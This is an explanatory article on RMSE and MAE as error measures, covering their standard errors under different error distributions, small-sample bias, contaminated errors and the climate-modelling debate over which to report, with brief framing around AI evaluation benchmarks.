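# RMSE, MAE and the measurement of error in AI capability and safety evaluations

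## RMSE, MAE and how far each varies from sample to sample

Root mean square error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) each summarize a list of errors as a single number. An error here is the difference between an estimate or prediction and the value it is checked against, such as a forecast temperature minus the thermometer reading. MAE is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. Both have the same units as the original quantity, and many fields report them together as measures of how wrong a model typically is.

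Evaluating AI systems produces errors of this kind in several places. Researchers predict a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and later compare the prediction with the measured score. They also compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, or an automated judge's grade with a person's. The published summary is usually one number from one test set, and a second test set of the same size, collected in the same way, would have given a somewhat different number. How much the number varies depends on how many errors it summarizes, the shape of their distribution, and whether it is an RMSE or an MAE.

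### Five errors worked through

Suppose someone predicts a model's scores on five benchmarks and misses by +1, −1, +2, −2 and +4 points. The sizes of the errors are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and their average, the MAE, is 2 points. The squared errors are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 16. Their average, the mean squared error (MSE), is 5.2, and its square root, the RMSE, is 2.28 points.

The gap between 2 and 2.28 has an exact meaning. The variance of any list of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Apply that to the sizes of the errors, written |e|, and the average of the squares is the MSE, while the square of the average is MAE². Rearranged:

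RMSE² = MAE² + variance of |e|

In the example, the variance of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 is 1.2. Adding this to the squared MAE, 4, gives the squared RMSE, 5.2. A variance cannot be negative, so RMSE is never below MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasting, attributes RMSE's greater sensitivity to outliers to this variance term.

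Sets of errors with the same MAE can have different RMSEs. With an MAE of 2 points, five errors of size 2 give an RMSE of 2, while four perfect predictions and one miss of 10 points give an RMSE of 4.47. This is the largest RMSE possible for five errors with that MAE, because RMSE can be at most √n times the MAE, where n is the number of errors. An MAE of 2 points could therefore come from a predictor that is always slightly off or from one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

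### The standard error of each number

If an evaluation were repeated many times, each time with n fresh items (questions, tasks or scenarios) from the same source, the RMSE and MAE would vary from one repetition to the next. The distribution of a statistic's values over these repetitions is its sampling distribution, and the standard deviation of that distribution is its standard error. The standard error can be found without repeating the evaluation, because it follows from the distribution of the individual errors. Below, E stands for an average over the whole population of possible errors.

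MAE is the easy case, since it is a plain average of n values of |e|. The variance of an average of n independent values is the variance of one value divided by n, and the identity above supplies the variance of |e|:

standard error of MAE = √((E e² − (E|e|)²) / n)

The MSE is also a plain average, but of squared errors. The variance of one squared error is E e⁴ − (E e²)², so the variance of the MSE is that quantity divided by n. Dividing again by (E e²)² gives the relative variance, (κ − 1)/n, where κ = E e⁴/(E e²)² is the kurtosis about zero. Kurtosis is 3 for normal errors and higher for errors with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common.

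One step remains, from the MSE to its square root. A small percentage change in a number changes its square root by half that percentage (a number 2% larger has a root about 1% larger). The relative standard error therefore halves:

standard error of RMSE ≈ RMSE × √((κ − 1) / (4n))

Bickel and Lehmann (1976), in *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models. III. Dispersion*, derive the same expression for the root mean square about a known centre. The MAE formula is exact at every n, while the RMSE formula is an approximation that improves as n grows. Both assume independent errors. If items come in groups whose errors rise and fall together, such as ten questions about one passage, the true standard errors are usually larger than these formulas give.

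The standard errors of RMSE and MAE should be compared relative to the size of each measure. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 100 errors gives RMSE a standard error of 0.071 and MAE one of 0.060. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* takes the lower sampling variance of MAE as a sign that MAE is more robust. But for those errors the RMSE is 1 and the MAE is only 0.80, and a smaller measure can vary less in absolute terms while being less precisely estimated. Bickel and Lehmann point out that multiplying a statistic by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, without changing the information in the statistic. Dividing each standard error by the value of its measure removes this effect and reverses the ranking, giving 7.1% for RMSE and 7.6% for MAE.

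### Normal, Laplace and Student t errors

Three families of error distribution cover most cases. The normal distribution is the bell curve. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall away exponentially. Student's t distribution looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, which get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. It is almost normal at 100 degrees of freedom and far from normal at 5. *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (Hodson, 2022) shows that squared error suits normal errors and absolute error suits Laplace errors.

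The standard errors below come from applying the two formulas to a sample of 100 errors, using moments tabulated in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014). The paper studies the standard deviation and the mean deviation of a set of data, which match RMSE and MAE in large samples when the errors are symmetric around zero. The uniform distribution, in which all errors between two limits are equally likely, represents very light tails.

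| Errors | Kurtosis | RMSE/MAE | Standard error of RMSE | Standard error of MAE | Efficiency of MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 1.15 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 0.60 |
| Normal | 3 | 1.25 | 7.1% | 7.6% | 0.88 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 4 | 1.29 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 1.12 |
| Laplace | 6 | 1.41 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 1.25 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 1.36 | 14.1% | 9.2% | 2.35 |

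The last column is the squared ratio of the two standard errors, which gives the relative number of test items the two statistics need for equal precision. With normal errors, RMSE on 88 items is as precise as MAE on 100. With t-distributed errors at 5 degrees of freedom, RMSE needs about 235 items to match MAE on 100. The two are equally precise at about 15 degrees of freedom, where few people could tell the t distribution from a normal one by looking at a histogram.

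Gerstenberger and Vogel also checked how well large-sample theory holds for small samples, drawing 100,000 samples at each of five sizes from 5 to 500. At 50 and 500, the simulated efficiencies were mostly close to the theoretical ones. Convergence was slow for the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, where the efficiency of the mean deviation was 1.11 with five observations, 1.67 with 50 and 1.98 with 500, still short of the limiting 2.35. The gap arises because occasional samples have an enormous MSE, and taking the square root shrinks those more than the halving rule allows for, so the formula overstates how much RMSE varies. The simulations suggest that the table's 14.1% for RMSE should probably be nearer 12%, which is still clearly higher than MAE's 9.2%.

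The ratio of RMSE to MAE gives a quick first indication of tail weight, with benchmarks of 1.25 for normal errors and 1.41 for Laplace errors. It can also be used to estimate the precision of the MAE, a use that seems underappreciated. The standard error of the MAE, divided by the MAE, is √((ratio² − 1)/n), so a reader needs only the two published figures and the number of items, not the raw errors. For example, an RMSE of 6 points and an MAE of 4 on 100 items give a ratio of 1.5 and a relative standard error of about 11%.

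The ratio of RMSE to MAE is only a rough measure of tails. Laplace errors have a higher ratio in the table than t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, but the t errors reduce the precision of RMSE more. The two distributions have almost the same share of errors more than four standard deviations from zero, about one in 286 for Laplace and one in 280 for t. Beyond eight standard deviations, the shares are one in 82,000 and one in 6,800. Kurtosis gives these remote errors great weight because it uses the fourth power of each error. The ratio uses only the second power and responds more to the Laplace distribution's many tiny errors near zero. A shared offset also distorts the ratio. If predictions are too high by an average of two standard deviations of the scatter, and the scatter is normal, the ratio is 1.11, which a reader could mistake for a sign of light tails.

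Bickel and Lehmann prove that, for symmetric errors, the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation is never below a quarter. Their proof uses an inequality between moments, which implies that the kurtosis is always at least the square of the RMSE/MAE ratio. Substituting this into the two formulas shows that the relative standard error of RMSE is at least half that of MAE. For errors that are mixtures of normal distributions with a common centre, the minimum efficiency rises to 0.48. Choosing MAE purely for precision therefore risks needing up to four times as many items as RMSE would, but the efficiency has no upper limit, so the possible loss from choosing RMSE is unbounded.

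### Where the formulas stop working

If errors follow a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the probability of an error larger than x falls off roughly as 1/x^ν, so the average of |e|^k is finite only when k is less than ν. Each of the quantities above depends on this average for a particular k.

At 4 degrees of freedom or fewer, E e⁴ is infinite, so the MSE has no finite standard error and the standard-error formula for RMSE can't be used. Sample RMSE still approaches the population value as items accumulate, but more slowly. With 3 degrees of freedom, its typical deviation from that value shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root, so halving it takes about eight times as many items rather than the usual four. By contrast, MAE's relative standard error at 3 degrees of freedom is about 12% on 100 items, and it shrinks with the square root of n as usual. Gerstenberger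 and Vogel state that the standard deviation needs finite fourth moments for its sampling distribution to approach a normal one, while the mean deviation needs only finite second moments.

At 2 degrees of freedom or fewer, E e² is also infinite, and so is the population RMSE. The RMSE of any actual test set is still finite, because it is computed from finitely many errors, but it tends to grow with the size of the test set. The larger of two evaluations of the same system will therefore tend to have the higher RMSE. MAE has no finite standard error in this range either, though the population MAE is finite above 1 degree of freedom.

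An analyst cannot see directly whether a real test set has crossed one of these lines, and has to estimate κ from the same errors used to compute the RMSE. The sample kurtosis of n errors cannot exceed n, whatever the population, so the formula with this estimate can never give a relative standard error above 50%. Worse, a test set that happens to contain no extreme errors makes both the RMSE and the kurtosis estimate too low, so the standard error is small even though the RMSE is wrong. The bootstrap, which recomputes the statistic on samples redrawn from the data, cannot supply the missing extreme errors.

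### Why RMSE runs low in small samples

MAE is unbiased at every sample size: averaged over all possible test sets of n items, it equals the population MAE exactly. The MSE is unbiased too. RMSE is not, and the square root is to blame. Take two equally likely test sets with MSEs of 4 and 16. The average MSE is 10, whose root is 3.16, but the two RMSEs are 2 and 4 and average only 3. The root pulls high values down more than it pulls low ones, and the wider the MSE varies, the larger the shortfall. Carrying the approximation of the square root one term further puts it at about

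(κ − 1) / (8n)

as a fraction of the population RMSE. For normal errors that comes to 2.5% with ten items and 0.25% with a hundred. For t errors at 5 degrees of freedom the formula gives 10% with ten items, which is too much: the simulations of Gerstenberger and Vogel imply a shortfall of about 5% for the closely related standard deviation.

On a test set of one item, RMSE and MAE both equal the size of the single error, so the average one-item RMSE equals the population MAE. As n increases, the average RMSE rises towards the population RMSE. Zhu (2022), in *Statistical parameters for assessing environmental model performance related to sample size*, measured this rise using the errors of four algorithms that use satellite measurements of sea water's colour to estimate how strongly it absorbs light. Zhu applied all four to a data set of 500 simulated samples and two of them to another of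 656 field samples, then drew 400 random subsets at every size. Average MAE stayed flat, while average RMSE rose and levelled off after about 20 to 50 samples. The ratio of RMSE to MAE was between 1.8 and 2.9, far above the ratio for Laplace errors. For one algorithm the full-data RMSE was 0.261 and the MAE 0.090, so the RMSE from a single sample would on average be about a third of the full-data RMSE.

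MAE is unbiased, so its average over all small test sets is correct, but a typical small test set can still give the wrong value. When a few rare errors are very large, most small test sets miss them and give an MAE below the population value, while a few include one and give an MAE far above it. Zhu's calculations show that MAE can also drift upwards with sample size if we take the median over subsets instead of the mean.

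The bias matters little in a single evaluation. With ten normally distributed errors, the RMSE is 2.5% too low on average, but its standard error is 22%. The bias matters more when someone averages many RMSEs from small samples. Averaging across fifty groups of ten items reduces the standard error to about 3%, but the bias is still 2.5%. Averaging the fifty MSEs and then taking the square root avoids the bias.

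Comparing test sets of unequal size is also risky. Zhu asks which of two algorithms is better when one has an RMSE of 0.12 on 15 validation samples and the other has 0.23 on 1,000. If the errors are normal, the first figure has a standard error of about 18% and a bias under 2%, and the gap between the algorithms is probably real. With a kurtosis of 20, the same formulas give 56% and 16%, although these values are rough for so few samples, and the comparison is nearly worthless. Zhu's remedy is to report RMSE divided by √n, which is roughly the standard error of the average signed error. It does not measure the uncertainty of RMSE or MAE, and because it shrinks as n grows, it favors a model with a larger test set even when its predictions are no better.

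### Tukey's contaminated errors

Squared error came to be preferred for a good reason. The astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean deviation in 1914, but in 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher replied that for strictly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. This is the 0.88 in the table. Forty years later, John Tukey asked how much Fisher's result depends on the data being strictly normal. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) recounts this history.

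In Tukey's model most errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a small fraction ε come from a normal distribution three times as wide. Take ε = 5%. The mean square is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4. A normal distribution's mean fourth power is 3 times the fourth power of its standard deviation, so here it is 3 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 81) = 15, and the kurtosis is 15/1.4² = 7.65. The mean size of an error is 0.798 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 3) = 0.878. The contamination has raised the mean size by 10%, the mean square by 40% and the mean fourth power fivefold, and it is the fourth power that sets the precision of RMSE. The same arithmetic for other fractions, again with 100 errors, gives:

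| Share of wide errors | Kurtosis | RMSE/MAE | Standard error of RMSE | Standard error of MAE | Efficiency of MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.253 | 7.1% | 7.6% | 0.88 |
| 0.175% | 3.33 | 1.258 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 1.00 |
| 0.8% | 4.35 | 1.272 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 1.35 |
| 5% | 7.65 | 1.348 | 12.9% | 9.0% | 2.03 |
| 10% | 8.33 | 1.401 | 13.5% | 9.8% | 1.90 |

With no contamination, RMSE is more precise than MAE. The two are equally precise when just under one error in 500 comes from the wide distribution, and at 5% RMSE needs twice as many items to match MAE. Tukey put the point of equal precision at 0.8%. Hampel gives 0.18%, a correction he credits to Peter Huber, and Gerstenberger and Vogel refine it to 0.175%. The correction strengthens Tukey's point, because MAE is already clearly more precise at 0.8%.

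An analyst would find it hard to spot the contamination and switch to MAE. At the contamination rate where the two measures tie, 84% of test sets of 100 items contain no wide error, and the RMSE/MAE ratio rises only from 1.253 to 1.258. Even at 5% contamination, a hundred errors include about five wide ones, of which only one or two lie beyond three standard deviations. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's warning about "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality" and his remark that the problem is one of large samples. The simulations also show the effect growing with sample size. At 0.8% contamination, the mean deviation has no advantage with five observations, but its relative efficiency is 1.20 with 50 and 1.33 with 500.

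The threefold spread is a modest assumption. Bickel and Lehmann computed the same efficiency for wider spreads. When 2.5% of errors come from a distribution four times as wide, it is 3.1, and at six times as wide it is 5.2. MAE's advantage depends on the wide errors being rare. When they make up half of all errors, RMSE is again slightly more efficient (0.95 and 0.85 for the same two spreads).

Whether 5% is realistic depends on the data. Hampel collected reports of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, and found 8 to 12% in a spot check of a clinic's medical records and 5 to 7% in readings of seismograms. He concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". For careful measurements without obvious gross errors, he relied on Harold Jeffreys, whose analysis of nine long series pointed to t distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees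 of freedom. These findings come from people reading instruments and copying figures, mostly before 1970, and don't automatically apply to a language model's errors. Still, they make exact normality a poor default assumption, and MAE is more precise than RMSE across the range of degrees of freedom Jeffreys found.

Gerstenberger and Vogel recommend a third option, Gini's mean difference, which is the average distance between all pairs of observations. Its efficiency is 0.98 for normal data and 2.15 for t data with 5 degrees of freedom. There is a strong case for using it to measure spread, but it has a serious defect as a measure of error. Adding 10 points to every error leaves all the pairwise distances unchanged, so a predictor that is always 10 points too high would score as perfect.

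### Description, precision and cost

The efficiency results so far show only which statistic a test set of a given size estimates more precisely. They cannot settle which statistic describes the errors or which gives the right weight to the errors a user cares about, although people often use them to decide both.

For normal errors centred on zero, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE, so either can be calculated from the other. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* recommends this conversion for real-time forecasting, where some of the observations used as checks may be bad. For Tukey's errors at 5% contamination, the MAE of 0.878 converts to 1.10, which matches neither the true RMSE of all the errors (1.18) nor the standard deviation of the well-behaved majority (1). An efficiency of 2.03 means that the test set estimates the population MAE more precisely than the population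 RMSE, each judged against its own target, but it does not make one a good estimate of the other. Somebody still has to decide whether the wide errors are faults in the checking data, whose influence the summary should limit, or real failures of the predictor, which it should include.

The statistic that varies less from sample to sample can be the one that reflects the harm from errors less well. Suppose one predictor misses by 2 points on each of five items, and another is exact on four and misses by 8 on the fifth. The MAEs are 2 and 1.6 and the RMSEs are 2 and 3.58, so the second predictor is better by MAE and the first is better by RMSE. MAE ranks them correctly if the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. RMSE ranks them correctly if the harm grows with the square of the error, so that a miss of 8 does sixteen times the harm of a miss of 2. If only misses above 5 points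 do any harm, the right summary is the share of errors above 5 points.

The choice of metric also affects which prediction is best. Suppose a quantity is 0 with probability 60% and 10 with probability 40%. Predicting the median, 0, gives the lowest MAE, while predicting the mean, 4, gives the lowest RMSE. A model tuned to minimize MAE will therefore predict below the average outcome on quantities skewed like this one, and a reader who judges it by RMSE is using a metric it wasn't tuned for.

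A user who cares about rare large errors therefore has a good reason to ask for RMSE even where MAE is easier to estimate, but should expect to need more test items in that case. With normal errors, reducing the relative standard error to 5% takes 200 items for RMSE and about 230 for MAE. With t-distributed errors at 5 degrees of freedom, the formulas give 800 items for RMSE and 340 for MAE.

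## The dispute over RMSE and MAE in climate and weather modelling

Climate and weather researchers have argued over RMSE and MAE for about twenty years. In their work, an error is usually the difference between a modelled value, such as a month's rainfall at a weather station, and the value an instrument recorded there.

The dispute began when the climate researchers Willmott and Matsuura (2005) called RMSE an "inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error" in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*. They argued that RMSE depends on the average size of the errors (the MAE), how much the sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. They wanted researchers to compare models by MAE instead.

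### Average size, variability and √n

Willmott and Matsuura used sets of four errors to show that RMSE mixes the average size of errors with their variability. If all four errors are 2, MAE and RMSE are both 2. If the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 8, MAE is still 2 but RMSE is 4. Willmott, Matsuura and Robeson (2009), in *Ambiguities inherent in sums-of-squares-based error statistics*, extended this criticism to the standard deviation and other statistics based on squares.

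This part of the argument is correct, but neither measure determines the other. Errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8 give an RMSE of 4 and an MAE of 2, while four errors of 4 give the same RMSE but an MAE of 4. Gorard (2004), in *Revisiting a 90-year-old debate*, plotted the mean deviation against the standard deviation for 255 sets of ten random numbers and found that any value of one could occur with several values of the other. Concluding that RMSE is the ambiguous measure therefore assumes that "average error" means the average size of the errors.

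The dependence on √n is a weaker point. The upper limit on RMSE, √n times the MAE, rises with n, but RMSE itself need not. The errors 0, 0, 0 and 8 have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 4, which is exactly at the limit because one item holds all the error. If four more items have the same errors, the limit rises to 5.66, but MAE is still 2 and RMSE is still 4. To stay at the limit with an MAE of 2, one item would still have to hold all the error, which would be 16 with eight items and 200 with a hundred.

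Real errors don't get larger as the test set grows. If they come from one population with finite variance, the average squared error approaches the population value as n increases, so RMSE approaches a constant. For normal errors that constant is about 1.25 times the MAE, although the upper limit on RMSE, √n times the MAE, rises from 10 times the MAE with 100 items to 100 times with 10,000.

RMSE was also far below the limit for the ocean-colour errors that Zhu studied. With 500 samples, the limit is 22 times the MAE, but the RMSE of the four algorithms was at most 2.9 times the MAE. Zhu also generated 10,000 artificial errors from each of four distributions. Average RMSE levelled off after the first few samples for normal, exponential and lognormal errors and was nearly flat for uniform errors, as expected from the small-sample bias of RMSE.

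Willmott and his colleagues later argued, more convincingly, that RMSE often increases when researchers extend the area or period they study, because a larger domain tends to include more outliers. But the increase comes from the kind of errors in the sample, not from the sample's size. Adding mountain stations to a data set from the plains can raise both RMSE and MAE, while adding more plains stations should change neither very much. For the same reason, RMSEs from 500 and 5,000 items of the same kind are usually comparable, but RMSEs from two sets of 500 items may not be if one set is harder.

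### Whether RMSE makes models look worse than they are

That argument about larger domains comes from Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura's 2017 article in the Earth-science magazine Eos, *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*. They wrote that RMSE "erratically" overestimates average error, and that policymakers who rely on the RMSEs reported by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are probably underestimating the accuracy of climate models.

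Their example used monthly rainfall at stations across South America over five years. They left out each station's recorded total, estimated it from surrounding stations, and compared the estimate with the record. The gap between RMSE and MAE was larger at some stations near the equator, where rainfall is heavier and more variable.

The charge of overestimation is fair against anyone who takes RMSE to be the average size of an error, and some teaching material encourages this reading. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a training page on weather forecasting, describes both statistics as measuring the average magnitude of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, a reader who believed this would think the average error was 25% larger than it is. A reader who understands RMSE would not make this mistake, and replacing RMSE with MAE doesn't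 make any forecast more accurate.

The Eos article goes further and rejects comparisons of competing models by RMSE, except in rare cases where the error distribution is known. This seems too strong. If two models make predictions for the same stations, the one with the lower RMSE has the lower average squared error, whatever the distribution. As the article points out, RMSE and MAE can move in opposite directions, but the choice between them then depends on how much harm large errors do.

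In Zhu's data the choice between RMSE and MAE would not have changed the ranking, but a different statistic would have. These are the results on the 500 simulated samples, where each error is the difference between an algorithm's estimate of light absorption and the known value:

| Algorithm | RMSE | MAE | Median absolute error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carder | 0.160 | 0.074 | 0.018 | 1.303 |
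| QAA | 0.261 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 2.741 |
| L98 | 0.313 | 0.173 | 0.068 | 1.756 |
| MM01 | 0.503 | 0.245 | 0.033 | 2.521 |

RMSE and MAE rank the four algorithms in the same order. The median absolute error, which half of the errors fall below, ranks QAA first and L98 last. On a typical sample, MM01 is about twice as accurate as L98, but its large errors are frequent enough to give it a higher RMSE and MAE.

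### Chai and Draxler's defence of RMSE

Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that some of these concerns were valid but did not justify avoiding RMSE. They were responding to the many researchers who had begun to cite Willmott and Matsuura when reporting MAE without RMSE.

To show that RMSE has a clear meaning, they simulated normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Five samples of four errors gave RMSEs from 0.65 to 1.48, while five samples of 100 gave RMSEs from 1.00 to 1.05. RMSE therefore approached the standard deviation as samples grew, and showed no sign of increasing with √n.

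The simulation makes a sample of 100 errors look more informative than it is. The RMSE of 100 normal errors has a standard error of 0.07, so five such RMSEs should typically span about 0.16. The published five span 0.05, and a span that narrow would occur only about 1% of the time. The five RMSEs from samples of four spread about as widely as expected.

Chai and Draxler also answered the objection by Willmott, Matsuura and Robeson that statistics based on sums of squares violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Suppose three models predict 0, 1 and 2 for the same quantity. The MSE between the outer two is 4, which is more than the sum of the two intermediate MSEs, 1 + 1, so MSE violates the rule. The corresponding RMSEs are 2, 1 and 1, which satisfy it. RMSE always satisfies the rule because it is the straight-line distance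 between two lists of n numbers, divided by √n. Chai and Draxler were right that RMSE satisfies the rule, but MAE does too, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Their treatment of outliers is less convincing. They argued that a normal distribution already accounts for outliers and their frequency, but also that analysts might be justified in discarding outliers "several orders larger than the other samples". In a reply to a referee during the open review of his 2022 paper, Hodson pointed out that these positions conflict. Under a normal distribution, only about one error in 16,000 is more than four standard deviations from zero, so an error a hundred times larger than the rest is strong evidence that the distribution isn't normal.

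Discarding even one error can change the result noticeably. QAA's largest error in the table, one of 500, is about 170 times its median error. It contributes 22% of the total squared error and 6% of the total absolute error. Removing it would lower RMSE by 12%, from 0.261 to 0.231, and MAE by 6%. The lower figures are better if the reference value was mistyped, but if the algorithm really failed, they leave out its worst failure. Gorard argues that analysts delete valid extreme values partly because they habitually square deviations.

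Chai and Draxler also described MAE as suitable for uniform errors, an odd example, since RMSE is clearly more precise than MAE for such errors. But they did not claim that RMSE is superior in general. They concluded that assessing a model often takes several metrics, including both RMSE and MAE.

### The likelihood argument

Hodson, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, thought that both sides had left out the theoretical reason for using either statistic. He argued that, without a prior reason to favor one model over another, researchers should prefer the model that makes the observed data most probable.

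Suppose the errors e are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The probability density of a single error is exp(−e²/2σ²) divided by σ√(2π). Because the errors are independent, the density of all n together is the product of the individual densities. This product, viewed as a score for the model, is the likelihood L. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − Σe²/(2σ²)

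The model's predictions affect only the last term. For any fixed σ, the likelihood is highest when Σe² is lowest. Dividing by n and taking the square root does not change which model has the lowest value, so the model with the lowest RMSE is the most likely one.

For Laplace errors with scale b, the density of a single error is exp(−|e|/b)/(2b), and the same steps give:

log L = −n log 2b − Σ|e|/b

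Now the predictions affect only Σ|e|, and the most likely model is the one with the lowest MAE.

Willmott and Matsuura's four-error sets (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 8) illustrate the difference when used as two models' errors on the same observations, with the spread fitted separately to each. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the two models are equally likely, because their MAEs are equal. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is the ratio of the RMSEs raised to the power n, the number of errors, which gives (4/2)⁴ = 16 in favor of the model that always misses by 2.

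The two formulas also show which distribution fits a set of errors better. The best-fitting σ is the RMSE and the best-fitting b is the MAE, which gives maximum log likelihoods of −n(log RMSE + 1.419) for the normal distribution and −n(log MAE + 1.693) for the Laplace. The Laplace distribution therefore fits better when RMSE is more than about 1.32 times MAE. For a given ratio above this threshold, the evidence for the Laplace grows stronger as n increases. At a ratio of 1.40, the data are about 3.5 times as probable under the Laplace as under the normal when n is 20, and about 250,000 times as probable when n is 200.

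This comparison covers only two distributions, and the better one may still fit badly. The RMSE/MAE ratios in Zhu's study all fit a Laplace distribution better than a normal one, but they are higher than Laplace errors would produce.

### Fisher's proof and Eddington's footnote

Eddington knew that his 1914 advice to use the mean deviation went against most textbooks. According to Gorard, Eddington had found that it worked better on real observations, and later said that most astronomers had found the same.

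Fisher (1920) answered with a proof for normal errors in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*. Gorard describes the result as a standard error 14% higher for the mean deviation, but 14% is the difference in variance, and the standard error is about 7% higher. Hodson recounts that Fisher let Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often gave better results in practice because observations usually include some outliers. Tukey's work on contaminated errors later supported Eddington's point.

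Gorard tried to extend the case for the mean deviation, but he compared its variation with that of the standard deviation without adjusting for their different sizes. He drew 1,000 samples of ten numbers from the integers 0 to 19, which have a standard deviation of 5.77 and a mean deviation of 5. Both statistics varied by about 1.02 from sample to sample, and he concluded that the mean deviation was at least as efficient. Relative to their sizes, the variation was 18% for the standard deviation and 20% for the mean deviation, so the standard deviation was more precise.

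### Other error shapes

Hodson gives four options for handling errors that follow neither a normal nor a Laplace distribution. One is to improve the model itself, which he considers the most important for science but irrelevant to the choice of metric.

Another option is to transform the data. The flow of a river that never dries up is often approximately lognormal, so the errors in its logarithm tend to be closer to normal, and RMSE is a reasonable choice on the log scale. But zero has no logarithm, and replacing zeros with a small number works only if they are rare, because on a log scale the distance from 0.001 to 1 is as large as the distance from 1 to 1,000.

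A third option is to use a robust statistic, which outliers affect less. MAE is mildly robust. The median absolute deviation is more robust, and multiplying it by 1.483 makes it match the standard deviation for normal errors. However, it is inefficient when the errors are normal, and Hodson considers both statistics appropriate only for symmetric errors with a common centre.

The most flexible option is to write a likelihood for the actual errors. For a river that sometimes runs dry, an analyst can combine one component for the probability of zero flow with a lognormal component for positive flows. But the resulting number has no units. Analysts can use it to judge whether one model explains the data better than another, but a water manager can't learn from it how many cubic metres the forecast is likely to miss by.

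Two anonymous referees questioned parts of this argument in the open review. One doubted that analysts can usually obtain strong evidence for one metric over the other, and defended reporting several metrics as protection against mistakes. Hodson replied that the evidence is just the likelihood ratio, which is easy to calculate. He is right, but his reply weakens his claim that reporting both metrics is "unnecessary and potentially confusing" when the evidence clearly supports one. This is because a reader without the raw errors needs both RMSE and MAE to check which distribution fits better.

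The other referee asked what the metric is for. Hodson answered that it is for identifying the most likely model, which is a narrower purpose than many users have. A flood planner, for example, may reasonably give one very large error more weight than it would get in a likelihood that assumes Laplace errors.

### Replies since 2022

The same referee doubted that there had been a debate, since Willmott had never responded to Chai and Draxler. That still seems fair. Willmott and his co-authors restated their position in 2017 and 2023 without citing Chai and Draxler, and they did not cite Hodson in 2023 either.

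In *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, Robeson and Willmott (2023) tried to remove one of the practical advantages of squared error. MSE separates exactly into a systematic part, which a better model could correct, and an unsystematic part, which is scatter. MAE has no such natural separation, so they constructed one by dividing each absolute error among three components. Bias is a shift in the average prediction, proportionality error is a tendency to underestimate high values and overestimate low ones (or the reverse), and the rest is unsystematic.

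They tested it on a tree-ring reconstruction of the Colorado River's yearly flow. The MAE was 2.12 billion cubic metres, against an average flow of 18.53 billion. Proportionality error made up 34% of the MAE, mostly because the reconstruction underestimated the flow in high-flow years. An earlier correction had reduced this share to 19%, but the MAE only to 2.05 billion. In their view, the MSE-based split understated the systematic error.

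In Robeson and Willmott's small worked example, the MSE version gives an odd result. One of the six predictions is exactly right, yet it accounts for about a quarter of the combined systematic and unsystematic totals, because two imaginary errors of opposite sign cancel at that point. The MAE version avoids this, but its components depend on a weighting rule that Robeson and Willmott chose. In the same example, the predictions are too low by 1 on average, but the bias component is only 0.67. They acknowledge that their method shrinks the bias, and recommend reporting the average signed error as well.

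Many researchers report both statistics, which Hodson (2022) described as standard practice. *Leveraging Remote Traffic Data for Local Air Pollutant Estimation* (2026), a study of London monitoring sites, gives RMSE and MAE in micrograms per cubic metre and describes MAE as more robust to outliers. However, it measures how much extra predictors help by the percentage change in RMSE alone, so a few large errors can strongly influence the comparison.

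### Independent errors with measurable sizes

Hodson's derivation multiplies the probabilities of individual errors, which is valid only if the errors are independent. One of his referees noted that errors in river models are usually strongly correlated over time, so a model that underestimates the flow today will probably underestimate it tomorrow. Hodson agreed that this was important but thought it too advanced for a short introduction.

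Correlation between errors can greatly weaken the evidence that one model is better than another. Suppose one model's RMSE is 5% higher than another's on 100 observations. If the errors are independent and normal, the likelihood ratio is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 to 1 in favor of the model with the lower RMSE. If the observations are instead ten groups of ten identical errors, the RMSEs are the same, but there are only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the ratio is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6 to 1.

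Both sides also assumed that every prediction has an error of meaningful size, such as 3 or 30 millimetres of rain, but some predictions do not. *Geometry-Aware Smoothing Selection for Noisy Scattered Surface Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ways of fitting smooth surfaces to scattered measurements, including water-quality data, reports RMSE and MAE along with the 95th percentile and the largest error. It counts fits that return no finite prediction separately, since a method could otherwise lower both averages by failing on the hardest cases. For one method, the error in locating the surface's highest point is available only where the fit covers the whole grid, so the paper warns against comparing its average for this error directly with those of methods without this restriction.

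## Heavy-tailed errors in machine-learned predictions of chemical properties

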